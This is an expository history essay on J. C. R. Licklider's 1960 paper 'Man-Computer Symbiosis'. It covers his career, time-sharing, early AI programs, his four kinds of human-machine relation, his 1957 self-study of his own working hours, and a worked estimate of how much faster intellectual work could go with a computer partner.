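# Licklider's 1960 Forecast: Human-Computer Partnership as an Interim Before Machine Dominance

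## Licklider and the computers of 1960

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider forecast that people and computers would before long think through problems together, each supplying what the other lacked. He thought this close partnership, which he called man-computer symbiosis, would outperform either people or the computers of his day working alone. He conceded that machines by themselves would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, but he expected "a fairly long interim" first, in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances.

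The paper is dated March 1960 and takes up eight pages of the first volume of the *IRE Transactions on Human Factors in Electronics*, a journal of the Institute of Radio Engineers. The journal received the manuscript on 13 January and a revised version five days later. Licklider credits the Air Force Office of Scientific Research with most of the support for the background work. The publication date is sometimes wrongly given as 1962. The error matters a little because, by the end of that year, some of what Licklider had described as a prospect was running in his own company's offices.

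The only experiment Licklider reported in the paper was an informal study of how he spent his own working hours. When the historians William Aspray and Arthur Norberg asked him about the paper's origin in *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (1988), he said that it did not come from any particular research project. He described it as a general statement about dividing intellectual work into a creative part and a routine part that somebody could program.

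### Licklider's career to 1962

Licklider (1915–1990) studied psychology, mathematics and physics at Washington University in St. Louis, his home town, and took his doctorate at the University of Rochester in 1942 with a study of how animals' brains respond to tones. That year he joined the Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory at Harvard, which was working on the wartime problem of poor radio communication with aircraft. According to *Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider*, a memoir by his MIT colleague Fano, his best-known result there was that listeners could still understand a surprising amount of speech after he had clipped it so severely that only the moments at which the wave changed sign survived.

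Licklider's work on clipped speech also led him to digital computers. He wanted to generate arbitrary on-off patterns several seconds long and test how they sounded, but the electronic switches cost about $25 apiece and he could not afford enough. So, as he told Aspray and Norberg, he would "sneak into some of the digital computers that were being built" and program those.

After the war he regularly attended the weekly discussions that the mathematician Norbert Wiener held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 40 or 50 people from different fields. Wiener's subject was cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Licklider found some of it hard to follow, and his friend Walter Rosenblith would explain it to him on the drive home. The discussions still helped his work on hearing. His 1951 theory of pitch perception rests on the observation that the nervous system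 could carry out, at least roughly, the delaying, multiplying and averaging that one of Wiener's mathematical functions requires. Because he already described hearing as a computation, he was closer than most psychologists to the idea that brains and computers could work together.

Licklider moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in July 1950, according to Fano, or in 1949, according to the biographical sketch *Joseph C. R. Licklider*. He soon joined a study of air defence that, as he remembered it, needed "one psychologist and 20 physicists". The study led MIT to set up the Lincoln Laboratory, whose engineers were to feed signals from several radars into a digital computer, locate enemy bombers and direct fighters to intercept them. The system still needed people as flight controllers, so somebody had to work out what they should see and how they should respond. Licklider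 helped create a group to do this, about half experimental psychologists and half electrical engineers.

The demonstration system ran on a computer called Whirlwind. It displayed the radar tracks on large cathode-ray tubes, and an operator could select a location by pointing a light gun at the screen. Fano stresses that this was Licklider's first close encounter with a powerful digital computer. Whirlwind answered its operator at once, while most people who needed a computation in the 1950s never got near the machine that did it. The Air Force's full system, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment or SAGE, used computers that weighed three hundred tons each.

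Licklider's laboratory had analogue computers, which represent quantities by continuously varying voltages. By the mid-1950s he had concluded they were too inflexible for his models of the brain. Wesley Clark, a computer designer at Lincoln Laboratory, urged him to spend a couple of hours a day at a new digital machine, the TX-2, but Licklider decided he could not do that and also build up a psychology department. In the spring of 1957 he gave up a tenured post to become a vice-president of Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), an acoustics consultancy founded by MIT professors.

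Within months Licklider asked BBN to buy a digital computer. Leo Beranek, then the firm's president, tells the story in *A Culture of Innovation* (2011), edited by Walden and Nickerson. The computer cost about $30,000, and BBN had never spent close to that on a single piece of research apparatus. When Beranek asked what he would do with it, Licklider answered, "I don't know". The machine, a Librascope LGP-30, disappointed him. An analogue computer solved one of his models 30 times a second and displayed the result while he turned the knobs. The LGP-30 took two and a half days to solve the same model and made errors. He learned to program on it, but Edward Fredkin, the young programmer who taught him, thought he was much better at high-level ideas than at code.

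The PDP-1, the Digital Equipment Corporation's first computer, offered what Licklider wanted. It had a screen, a light pen and a typewriter, and was meant for one person sitting in front of it. BBN borrowed the prototype and then leased the first production model in 1960. Rheingold (1985), in a popular history, presents the PDP-1 as the inspiration for the 1960 paper and quotes Licklider on his "religious conversion" to interactive computing. Conflicting accounts of when the prototype arrived make this less certain. Beranek traces the loan to a visit in the fall of 1958, and Licklider remembered a delivery in 1959. Fredkin, however, recalled first seeing the machine at a conference in December 1959, which would mean the prototype reached BBN early in 1960. If Fredkin was right, Licklider wrote the paper with almost no experience of the PDP-1 and based his ideas on what he had seen at Lincoln.

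He stayed at BBN until October 1962, when he went to the Pentagon to direct a new computing office at the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Fano judged that the research programme Licklider launched there was the one he had outlined in the paper.

### Batch processing and time-sharing

In 1960, people usually used computers through batch processing, submitting a finished program and waiting hours or days for printed results. According to Rheingold, the user wrote the program and its data in a programming language, had both punched onto boxes of cards, and took the boxes to a computer centre, where only a specialist was allowed to submit them to the machine. The same specialist later returned the printout, which could be useless if a single card had been mistyped.

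Licklider showed the problem with this by imagining an officer who tries to direct a battle with a computer's help. The officer formulates his problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate the answer. It prints a 20-foot sheet of numbers, which only suggests a tactic that somebody should explore by simulation. By then the battle is over. A faster computer would hardly have helped, because the machine ran for less than six minutes of the week or so that had passed.

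Licklider deliberately chose a battle as his example. He thought that business usually moved slowly enough for briefings and conferences, and that a corporation president would want such a partnership "only as an avocation", but that a military commander might have ten minutes for a critical decision.

Licklider objected to the inflexibility of batch processing as well as its slowness. A batch program has to contain every alternative in advance, and if an unforeseen one turns up, the process stops until a programmer extends the program. That is tolerable for a problem someone has already stated, but it is a poor fit for formulative thinking, Licklider's term for working out what the problem is, because people tend to do that by trial and error and each trial could take a day.

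The obvious solution was to let the person work directly at the computer, but Licklider objected that any large computer of the day was "too fast and too costly for real-time cooperative thinking with one man". The expensive machine would stand idle while the user thought. Time-sharing avoids this waste by dividing one computer's time among many users, so that each can work with it directly. It relies on interrupts, which let an outside event such as a keystroke break into a running computation, and on a swapper, which exchanges one user's work for another's. Because computers are faster than people, each user should barely notice the others.

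Licklider expected that within 10 or 15 years there would be a "thinking center" combining the functions of a library with those of an interactive computer. Communication lines would connect such centres to each other and to individual users, who would share the cost of the memory and the programs.

Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that he had probably first heard of time-sharing from a young British speaker at a UNESCO meeting in Paris, which he dated to 1960. His own reference list dates UNESCO's Paris conference on information processing to June 1959. The earlier date fits better, because his January 1960 manuscript already describes time-sharing systems as "under active development". He gave most of the credit for turning the idea into action to John McCarthy, an MIT computer scientist who advised BBN.

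Time-sharing was still in development in early 1960, at least at BBN. The firm demonstrated it publicly in the fall of 1962 on a modified PDP-1 split into four parts, with one operator in Washington and two in Cambridge. Licklider called the work "more just an exercise", saying the computer was too weak for there to be much to share.

When Licklider began to finance time-sharing from ARPA, several leading computer specialists objected that on-line use wasted machine time and therefore public money. According to Fano, Licklider argued that industry could produce more computers on demand, though they were still expensive, but nobody could produce more creative and competent people. The dispute was about the relative price of machine time and human time, and the trend favored Licklider. He and his colleagues at BBN estimated that the computing power a given sum could buy was doubling every two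 years.

Time-sharing made direct use of a computer affordable, but did not ensure that it worked well. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer in California who was also trying to use computers to strengthen human thinking, had asked for a local computer of his own. Licklider instead had him connect a display to a time-shared machine elsewhere in the state. Engelbart later recalled the first year as "very unproductive" (quoted in Kita, 2003, *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*).

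Most generally available computers in 1960 offered nothing better than an electric typewriter for immediate exchange between user and machine. Licklider knew of no device that came close to the convenience of a pencil and pad, or of a blackboard shared by two engineers. He wanted a surface on which a person and a computer could both write and draw.

### Artificial intelligence in 1960

The name "artificial intelligence" was only a few years old. A small group of researchers had met at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956 to define the field, and by 1960 it consisted of a modest number of programs, each of which did one kind of task that people had thought required intelligence.

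Licklider's leading example was a program by Herbert Gelernter that proved theorems in plane geometry on an IBM 704, a large scientific computer. The program worked backwards from the theorem, searching for statements that would establish it, and checked them against a diagram to discard any that were plainly false. Licklider wrote that it worked at about the same pace as Brooklyn high school students and made similar errors, but he gave no figures for the comparison.

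For the rest, Licklider cited twelve works published between 1950 and 1959. Four deal with chess, four with recognising patterns such as printed characters, two with proofs in formal logic, and two with machines that learn or organise themselves. He described the programs as "capable of rivaling human intellectual performance in restricted areas". That description was generous, since at least one of the works, Claude Shannon's 1950 chess paper, explained how a computer could be programmed to play but did not report on a program that had played. The words "in restricted areas" are also an important qualification, since a chess program could not solve a geometry problem.

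Licklider singled out one program, the General Problem Solver, which he wrote "may remove some of the restrictions". Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw had built it. Given a starting state, a goal and a set of permitted operations, the program looked for a difference between the present state and the goal, chose an operation that would reduce it, and repeated the procedure. The method did not depend on the subject, so the same program could in principle work on any problem described in those terms.

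These programs also interested him for a practical reason. He had noticed that people give computers step-by-step courses to follow but give each other goals. A person traveling from Boston to Los Angeles, for example, does not need every turn written down. A computer that accepted goals would be far easier to think with, and problem-solving programs offered one way to build it. Licklider thought the exploratory work promising and its implications "far-reaching", but he judged that the results so far were not substantively important and amounted to "demonstration in principle". He believed a simpler approach, which he complained researchers had neglected, could succeed sooner. A person would call up ready-made pieces of program by name and string them together, like words in a sentence, as the problem took shape.

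## Four relations between people and machines

Licklider explained the partnership he hoped for by comparing it with other ways people and machines work together. A heading in his introduction, "Between 'Mechanically Extended Man' and 'Artificial Intelligence'", places the partnership between tools that a person directs and machines that think on their own. He also described mostly automatic systems in which people do the leftover jobs. That makes four relations, although he never numbered them and covered them all in little more than a page.

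Licklider compared these relations partly by what the person contributes. In the older systems, he wrote, the human operator supplied "the initiative, the direction, the integration, and the criterion". He did not define these words, but in their ordinary senses, initiative means starting the work, direction means steering it, integration means combining separate pieces of information into one picture, and the criterion is the standard for judging the result. He used "criterion" in that sense later in the paper, where he wrote that instructions to a person include a criterion for knowing when the task is finished.

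### Mechanically extended man

Licklider took this term from the title of *The Rational Behavior of Mechanically Extended Man*, a paper by the British aircraft designer J. D. North, dated September 1954 and issued from his company, Boulton Paul Aircraft. Licklider cited the paper for the phrase but did not summarise North's argument, so the description that follows is Licklider's.

North had practical reasons to think about the subject. According to the biographical sketch *John North*, he obtained a licence for a French gun turret with its own hydraulic generator and electric motor, which led to the Defiant, a fighter that carried its guns in a turret. After the war he adapted the generator to help work an aircraft's controls. The gunner in a powered turret is a good example of a mechanically extended man. He chooses the target, follows it, decides when to fire and sees whether he has hit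 it, while the machinery supplies the force.

Licklider wrote that machines of this kind had extended first the human arm and then the human eye. He gave no examples, but a telescope or radar set extends the eye much as a turret extends the arm. He did not consider such a system symbiotic, because it contained "only one kind of organism", the human, and everything else was there to help.

Most computing in 1960 arguably belonged here too, though Licklider did not classify it. A scientist who submitted a batch program had already decided what to calculate and in what order, so the computer extended his ability to calculate, as other machines extended the arm. Licklider accepted that this was adequate when the user could think through the whole problem in advance.

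### Humanly extended machines

According to Licklider, machines in some areas of technology had begun over the previous few years to replace people instead of extending them. The people who stayed were there "more to help than to be helped". In large computer-centred systems for information and control, they mainly did jobs that engineers had found infeasible to automate. Licklider called these systems semi-automatic and suggested that North might call them "humanly extended machines", a reversal of North's own phrase.

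Licklider almost certainly had SAGE in mind, the air-defence system he had worked on at MIT. In a November 1958 talk for an Air Force study, which Kita quotes, he said that its designers had planned it to be largely automatic and had added many operators to do tasks that turned out to be impracticable for the computer. The result was "too much a matter of men aiding the machine" to show what he meant by symbiosis.

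Licklider therefore had two reasons for refusing to call these systems symbiotic. Their designers had wanted full automation and fallen short of it, and the people still working in them helped the machines more than the machines helped them. The first reason is weaker. Two control rooms could have identical equipment and duties even if engineers had planned one as fully automatic and the other around its operators. An operator could move between them without noticing a difference, yet judged by the designers' intentions, only the first would be semi-automatic.

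The work people do is a better test, although it does not separate the two kinds of system completely. Licklider thought one of the operator's most important functions in existing man-machine systems was to handle very improbable situations. He expected people in the partnership to do the same, and to fill in wherever the computer had no applicable routine. But the operator of a semi-automatic system does not do the rest of the partner's work, such as deciding what the problem is.

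People in the same system can also have different relations to the machine. In an unpublished 1957 manuscript that Kita describes, Licklider proposed a computer centre with four groups of people. Scientists, engineers and other "thinkers" would use it for their own problems, "impedance matchers" would help them operate the equipment, and the other two groups were maintenance staff and programmers. Only the thinkers would be partners in the sense of the 1960 paper. The maintenance staff would help the machine, much like the operators he later objected to, so a partnership for some people could require others to serve the computer.

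Licklider considered only the operators inside a system when he distinguished those who use a machine from those who serve it, because in one sense every man-made system exists to help somebody, including people outside it. A fully automatic air-defence system would still protect a city, and to the city's residents it hardly matters whether the operators use the machine or serve it.

Kita contrasts Licklider's plans with Sabre, the reservation network that IBM developed for American Airlines. Every Sabre user followed the same established procedure, and Kita compares these users to radar sets that feed in data. The thinkers in Licklider's centres would use the same information in many different ways. This contrast captures what Licklider wanted better than the word "semi-automatic" does, because a reservation network could work exactly as its designers intended and still leave its users very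 little to think about.

### The fig tree and its insect

Licklider was using the term "man-computer symbiosis" by the summer of 1958. Kita traces it to the discussions of a committee on the roles of men in future Air Force systems. The 1960 paper explains the term with an example from biology. The fig tree cannot reproduce without the insect *Blastophaga grossorum*, its only pollinator, and the insect's larva lives in the tree's ovary and depends on the tree for food. The paper then quotes a dictionary definition of symbiosis: "living together in intimate association, or even close union, of two dissimilar organisms".

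The definition, two unlike organisms in close association, also fits a parasite and its host. The example implies more, because the fig tree and its insect need each other and both benefit. Licklider clearly wanted this stronger meaning, since he called their partnership "productive and thriving".

Applied to people and computers, the analogy implies that the partners are different in kind and that each depends on the other. The difference is easy to accept. Licklider thought people flexible but slow, and computers fast but tied to their programs, and he saw this as the reason to combine them. But he also wrote that the dissimilarity between human and computer languages "may be the most serious obstacle to true symbiosis". Kita reports that in the 1957 manuscript he had suggested that coupling would be much simpler if engineers could develop the machine "in part in man's image". Making the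 partnership easier in this way would make the partners more alike, and so less like the tree and the insect in the analogy.

Mutual dependence is harder to defend, because people had always managed to think without computers. Licklider's best answer is that people and computers depend on each other for particular tasks. He wrote that some problems "simply cannot be formulated without computing-machine aid", and that a program stops when it meets an alternative nobody foresaw. For work that combines these difficulties, the person and the computer need each other. For other work the person can do without the partnership, whereas the fig tree cannot do without its own. The comparison also fits poorly because Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to be only an interim.

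### Machines alone, and the four compared

The remaining relation has no operator. Licklider opened his 1958 talk with a parody of it, in which the President presses a golden button, wheels whirr, and the computer announces that it is glad he asked that question. He was mocking the popular idea of a computer that would soon run everything. In the 1960 paper he took the longer-term possibility seriously, but he did not say whether people would still set the goals once machines dominated thinking, or whether machines would set those too.

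The table below compares the relations using Licklider's four words. He applied them himself only to mechanically extended man. The other rows are inferences from his remarks elsewhere in the paper.

| Relation | Initiative | Direction | Integration | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanically extended man | Person | Person | Person | Person | Gunner in a powered turret |
| Humanly extended machine | Mostly the programmed procedure | Mostly the programmed procedure | Machine, with people filling gaps | Designers, through the program | SAGE, in Licklider's judgement |
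| Man-computer symbiosis | Person | Person, with suggestions from the computer | Shared | Person | None in 1960, according to Licklider |
| Machines alone | Machine | Machine | Machine | Left open | None in 1960, except in narrow tasks such as geometry proofs |

The rows for mechanically extended man and for symbiosis are more alike than Licklider's contrast between them suggests. In both, the person starts the work and judges the result, but what happens in between differs. A gun turret cannot show the gunner that he has picked the wrong target, whereas Licklider expected the computer to find flaws in the person's reasoning and reveal unexpected turns in a solution. It might also suggest a course of action, as SAGE already did. He thought that in many operations the two contributions would blend so completely that an analyst could hardly separate them.

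This makes the boundary between a tool and a partner a matter of degree, and how quickly a computer responds affects where it falls. A graph that comes back within seconds can change the scientist's next question while he is still working on the problem, but the same graph a week later is much less useful for that, even if the computer did the same work to produce it. This helps explain why Licklider included "very close coupling" in his description of symbiosis and spent so much of the paper on displays, languages and memory.

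### A sequence or a set of choices

Licklider's wording suggests that the four relations follow one another in time. He assigned mechanical extension to "the man-machine systems of the past" and described the replacement of operators as a change of the preceding few years. He hoped the partnership would come "in not too many years" and placed machine dominance in the distant future.

Licklider put the humanly extended machine before the partnership, so the machine's share of the work does not grow steadily across the sequence. A humanly extended machine already does most of the work, so by that measure it would come between the partnership and machine dominance. In his chronology, engineers had tried for full automation too early and would now give people a larger role for a time, before machines overtook them.

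Engineers would have to choose that change of course. Licklider's stated purpose was "to foster the development" of the partnership as well as to describe it. According to Kita, researchers of the time treated automation as an important goal for man-machine systems, and Licklider used the phrase "man-computer symbiosis" to redirect them. Kita also writes that the phrase expressed Licklider's opposition to automation. This goes too far if it means automation in general, since Licklider wanted computers to take over clerical work and, as Kita acknowledges, encouraged automating supporting functions. He objected to the idea that tasks such as planning and battle control would soon be completely automated.

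The alternatives also competed for money at the same time. In 1961 Licklider drafted a report for the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board on behalf of a committee on artificial intelligence, man-computer symbiosis and bionics (engineering modelled on living things). Kita finds that he presented symbiosis as the most practical of the three but recommended funding artificial intelligence as well. He admitted that the programmes overlapped, but justified funding both on the grounds that able young researchers were eager to do the work.

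The four relations are best understood as design choices whose merits change over time. In 1960 an engineer could build a tool or a semi-automatic system, or work towards a partnership, but could hand over whole tasks to a machine only in a few narrow areas. Better computers would add to these options and could make some of them pointless.

Ivan Sutherland, who succeeded Licklider as director of ARPA's computing office in 1964, thought the partnership would become pointless in this way. In a passage that Kita quotes, he considered a "semi-automated mathematical laboratory", in which a mathematician uses a computer to prove theorems he could not prove without one. Sutherland argued that the laboratory would be useless if artificial intelligence researchers then built a machine that could prove new theorems by itself. He predicted that in the distant future interest would shift from people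 and computers working together to computers that sense the world and interact with it directly.

Sutherland called the laboratory semi-automated, treating the partnership as unfinished automation. Licklider had described the systems he wanted to get away from in the same way. Licklider could have replied that a mathematician also has to decide which theorems are worth proving, and that help with this formulative thinking was one of the partnership's main aims. That reply works only while people still add something to the choice of problems. Licklider had already conceded that machines might eventually outdo people in most of the brain's functions, and he did not exempt choosing problems.

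## What each partner was to contribute

Licklider expected the interim to be "intellectually the most creative and exciting" period in human history. He reasoned that scientists spend most of their day on chores a computer could do faster, so handing these over would leave far more time for thinking. He acknowledged that this claim needed justification, and supported it with a record of his own working hours and a comparison of what people and computers do well.

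### The 1957 self-study

Licklider searched the literature on thinking and problem solving and found no study of mental work comparable to the time-and-motion studies of manual jobs, in which industrial engineers timed a worker's movements to find and cut the wasted ones. So in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what "one moderately technical person", himself, did during the hours he regarded as work.

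Licklider soon found that he was mainly keeping records, and that a complete log would have had to include the time he spent on the log. He settled for less detail than he had planned. Even so, he found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, decide or learn something he needed to know. He spent much more time obtaining information than digesting it. He spent hours plotting graphs and further hours teaching an assistant to plot them.

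His fullest example came from his research on hearing. He needed to compare the results of six experiments on how speech intelligibility, the share of speech that listeners understand, depends on how loud the speech is compared with the background noise. No two experimenters had defined or measured this speech-to-noise ratio the same way, so he spent several hours calculating to put the data into comparable form. Then he needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know.

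Licklider knew that a sample of one was inadequate, and he wrote that he hoped his pattern was not typical but feared it was. He did not mention the evidence's other weaknesses. He published neither the log nor the number of hours it covered, and he did not explain how he separated preparation from thought. He also moved from MIT to BBN in 1957, so the months he recorded may not have been typical even of him. In his summary he still cited "preliminary analyses" as a sign that the partnership would think much more effectively than a person alone, although the self-study is the only measurement of thinking he described.

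Licklider's figure of 85 per cent depends a good deal on where he drew the line between preparation and thought. Converting six definitions of a ratio into one takes judgement as well as arithmetic, because somebody has to work out what each experimenter measured. If Licklider counted all those hours as clerical, his 85 per cent included some thinking.

The figure also describes research done without a digital computer. Robert Rosin, who worked in Licklider's psychoacoustics laboratory as a student, recalls in *Joseph C. R. Licklider* that in 1956 he saw no computer equipment there and no sign that anyone processed data by computer. Licklider had analogue computers at MIT, so Rosin presumably meant digital ones. A scientist with access to a digital machine might have spent less time on calculation, though under batch processing he would have spent more on writing and correcting programs.

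Licklider admitted that "clerical feasibility", not his intellectual ability, determined to an embarrassing extent which problems he took on. Rheingold gives a likely example. Licklider's model of how the brain perceives pitch had become too complex for him to work out in a reasonable time, by hand or with the analogue computers he had. A time log would not include problems he never attempted, so the 85 per cent may understate how much the chores limited his work, even if he counted some thinking among them.

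In 1988 he told Aspray and Norberg about a similar experience with someone else's data. Jerry Elkind, an electrical engineer who did his graduate work under Licklider, had run experiments in which people tried to follow a moving target by hand. Elkind was fairly sure there were relationships in his results, but he had plotted them on a tall stack of graph paper and nobody could see all the sheets at once. So they marked every data point with a heavy blob and laid about a hundred sheets on the floor of an MIT building. When they looked down from the mezzanine where Licklider had his office, he said, "it was obvious what was going on".

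The story of the paper spread on the floor shows why Licklider cared about displays as well as calculation. Elkind had already measured and plotted his results but could not see them all together. Licklider added that in work like this he often knew how a result would come out before he had quite finished. Someone who could watch a graph take shape could stop early or change the question, saving work that faster calculation alone would not save.

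### Different strengths

Licklider concluded that machines could do most of these chores more effectively than people. But a scientist needs them done on many kinds of data and in an unpredictable order. When he compared six speech curves, for instance, he was unlikely to have a program ready for their particular definitions, and writing one might have taken longer than doing the calculations. He therefore wanted the computer to do the chores while a person decided, step by step, which one came next.

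Licklider explained why people and computers would fit together by comparing them in the language of communications engineering. He called people "noisy, narrow-band devices", meaning that they handle information slowly and make random errors, but noted that their nervous systems have very many channels active at the same time. Computers were very fast and very accurate, but could perform only one or a few elementary operations at once. People could also revise their plans in light of new information, while a computer of 1960 was tied to its program.

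People and computers also used different languages. Human languages have between 20 and 60 elementary symbols and are built around whole objects and actions. People also speak redundantly, so a listener can lose part of a message and still understand it, as Licklider's experiments with clipped speech had shown. Computer languages usually had two symbols, no redundancy, and no built-in concept of objects or actions.

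Licklider thought these differences made the partnership useful, because people and computers could each do things that were difficult or impossible for the other. The main difficulty was that they also differed in speed and language, which made it hard for them to work together. He considered his comparison "essentially valid", but warned that a rigorous version would need many qualifications and that general statements about computers' abilities were hazardous because computers were improving almost daily. The comparison was therefore a judgement about the computers of his day and the near future, and the division of labour he based on it could hold only while the differences lasted.

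### The division of labour

Licklider's 1960 paper mostly gives heuristic work to people and algorithmic work to computers. An algorithm is a definite procedure, such as the steps for converting one measure into another. A heuristic is a rule of thumb or informed guess that often helps and sometimes fails. In an interview about Project MAC, an MIT computing project that he funded from ARPA, Licklider said that almost all the time in his study of his own work had gone on "algorithmic things that were no fun". He said they were all necessary for "the few heuristic things that seemed so important".

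People would set the goals and supply the motivation, "at least in the early years". They would ask the questions, formulate the hypotheses, and think of mechanisms, procedures and models. Licklider expected their contributions to be "approximate and fallible, but leading", and to guide the general line of thought.

The computer would turn a hypothesis into a model and test the model against data. For example, a psychologist might propose, as Licklider had in 1951, that the nervous system detects pitch by a particular sequence of delays, multiplications and averages. The computer would run that sequence on recorded sounds and compare the resulting pitches with those listeners reported. The psychologist would describe roughly which data he wanted, and the computer would find possible matches for him to approve.

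People would also contribute a vague but useful memory of the literature. Licklider imagined a scientist who remembers that a certain person did some possibly relevant work in 1947, or at least soon after the war, and who has an idea of which journals might have published it. This memory is too imprecise to count as a reference, but it greatly narrows the search because it includes a judgement that the work might matter to a question its author never considered.

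The computer would do most of its work between human decisions. It would answer questions, carry out procedures, transform data, and estimate values between or beyond the measurements. It would plot graphs in whatever way the person asked, or in several ways if the person was unsure which would help. It would also convert static equations into moving models, so that the person could see how a system behaves instead of imagining it. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who later ran the ARPA office, returned to this idea in *The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968). They argued that people with a model in front of them that they can manipulate need only a few words, because they can point, sketch, nod or object, while people without one "merely make speeches at each other".

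People would do most of the evaluation, defining the criteria and judging the computer's output. Licklider allowed the computer to make "elementary evaluations" of suggested courses of action when there was enough data to support a formal analysis. It could use statistics, decision theory (which weighs the possible results of a choice by their likelihood and value) or game theory (which also considers what an opponent may do). A commander might get an estimate from the computer of how many bombers each plan would stop, but he would decide whether that was the right thing to maximise.

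People would also continue to handle very improbable situations. Licklider pointed out that unlikely events can matter together when there are enough of them. If a system could meet any of a thousand different emergencies, only one at a time, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring, the chance of meeting one of them would be 1 in 10. No programmer would write a thousand routines for events that will probably never happen, so people would have to handle any that did.

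Diagnosis, pattern matching and the recognition of relevant material fit this scheme less neatly. Licklider wanted the computer to do as much of these tasks as it profitably could, but he expected it to have "a clearly secondary status" in them. He gave no reason in principle why people should keep the lead. The division of work between person and computer depended more plainly on the quality of the programs here than in any other job on his list.

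The computer's secondary status in recognising relevance is also hard to reconcile with the self-study. Licklider counted searching for information among the clerical activities that filled his 85 per cent, and he spent more time obtaining information than digesting it. But searching also involves recognising which papers are relevant, and he assigned that mainly to people. The computer could fetch papers, sort them and follow up references, but the person would still have to look at them. So even on his own account of what each partner would do, the partnership could not have relieved him of the whole 85 per cent.

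The six speech curves illustrate how the division might work, although Licklider did not use them for this. The scientist decides to check whether the experiments agree, and he remembers roughly who did them. The computer finds the data and displays them. The scientist reads how each experimenter measured noise and chooses a common definition, and the computer converts the data and draws the curves together. If one curve lies apart from the rest, the scientist may suspect that its author measured the noise at a different point and ask the computer to redo the conversion on that assumption. In 1957 redoing it would have taken more hours of arithmetic, and he might well have skipped it.

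### What had to exist first

Licklider acknowledged that neither the equipment nor the programs for this partnership existed. He said it would need time-sharing, larger and better-organised memories, better languages for instructing computers, and new ways of getting information in and out.

Kita notes that time-sharing around 1960 could not support the intensive use of displays. For example, at Licklider's firm, BBN, each user of the time-shared PDP-1 had only a quarter of its single screen.

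Memory was further from what Licklider needed. He estimated that storing any appreciable part of a technical literature would take billions of bits and, unless prices changed markedly, billions of dollars. He remembered that the people in charge at MIT found McCarthy's request for a million bits of memory preposterous. At BBN, Licklider's project on the future of libraries could store about three short technical articles. In the 1960 paper, he proposed storing only the quantitative parts of papers and their references, and leaving the rest in books, which he admired as pieces of engineering. He also expected much of the memory to be permanent, since memory that the computer could read but not erase would be smaller and cheaper.

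A large memory is of little use if people cannot find things in it. In most computers, a program had to know the number of the location where an item was stored. Fredkin proposed an alternative called trie memory, from the word "retrieval", in which the computer looks up an item by spelling its name. The first letter leads to a set of cells, one for each possible second letter. The cell for the second letter leads to another set, and so on until the name ends and the computer reaches the stored information. Names that begin with the same letters share the start of their path, so "man" and "many" use the same first three steps.

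Licklider liked this partly because it suited imprecise human memory. If a scientist looked for a paper by "Egan, J. P." and found nothing, the computer could go back a step or two along the path and find "Egan, James". The scheme wasted space in a small memory but became more efficient as the memory grew. Fredkin tested this in an eight-hour simulation on a large IBM computer at Lincoln Laboratory, and the results were good enough that the laboratory gave him a second session. Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that Fredkin forgot to change the starting value for the program's random numbers, so the second session produced exactly the same figures as the first.

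Licklider wanted a shared writing surface on which a scientist would sketch a graph or write an equation in block capitals, and the computer would read the writing and immediately replace it with neat type. He later saw something close to this at the System Development Corporation, which ARPA was paying for research on military command. An editor there could write proofreader's marks on a translucent desk with a light pen, and the computer would make the corrections. Licklider thought it better than any editing he had seen with a mouse, but the projectors needed a dark room, where the editor could not read the book.

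Licklider also wanted a large wall display for teams that control vehicles together. Laboratory experiments had repeatedly found that operators worked better when they coordinated informally around a shared display than when they sat at separate consoles and relied on a computer to coordinate them. He wanted the computer to keep the display up to date while the operators coordinated their own work.

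Speech mattered to Licklider because he doubted that anyone could take a general or a company president away from work to learn typing. Machines that produced speech were already fairly advanced, and one commercial voltmeter read its measurements aloud digit by digit. Recognising speech was much harder. Two laboratories had built machines that recognised 98 per cent of naturally spoken digits, but he thought a real partnership would need about 2,000 words, half of them technical. Specialists agreed that nobody could yet build such a machine, although several organisations were willing to attempt it on a five-year schedule.

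Despite some progress, these obstacles remained two years later. In *On-Line Man-Computer Communication* (1962), Licklider and his BBN colleague Welden Clark wrote that communication between people and computers still needed much development before the two could work together effectively on formulative thinking.

### How much faster the work could go

Licklider never calculated how much the partnership would speed up intellectual work, but his 85 per cent figure allows a rough estimate. Suppose a computer does a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster than the person did, and the person does the rest at the old speed. The new time, as a share of the old, is (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*, and the overall speed-up is 1 divided by that.

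By Licklider's figure, a ten-hour job in 1957 would have involved 8.5 hours of preparation and 1.5 hours of thinking. If a computer did the preparation ten times faster, that part would take 51 minutes and the whole job 2 hours and 21 minutes, which is about 4.3 times faster. Even an infinitely fast computer would leave the 1.5 hours of thinking, so the job could never get more than about 6.7 times faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same point in 1967 about using many processors at once.

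The share of the work that the computer can take over matters more than its speed:

| Share of the work the computer does | Speed-up if it is 10 times faster | Ceiling if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 75 per cent | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 85 per cent | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| 90 per cent | 5.3 | 10.0 |

The computer's real share would probably have been below 85 per cent. Besides judging which papers were relevant, the person would have to tell the computer what to do, just as Licklider had spent hours telling his assistant how to plot. If instructing the computer and checking its results took up 10 of the 85 percentage points, the person would still do a quarter of the work, and the gain would fall from 4.3 times to 3.1. Licklider was interested in easier ways of giving instructions because, once the computer is fast, explaining the job takes up a large part of the total time.

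If the chores went ten times faster, thinking would take up about 38 minutes of each hour, up from about 9 in Licklider's 1957 routine. Some people may not be able to think that hard for so long, and some may get their ideas while plotting graphs. Licklider did not discuss either possibility in 1960, though his remark about seeing results before he had finished suggests that his chores and thinking partly overlapped.

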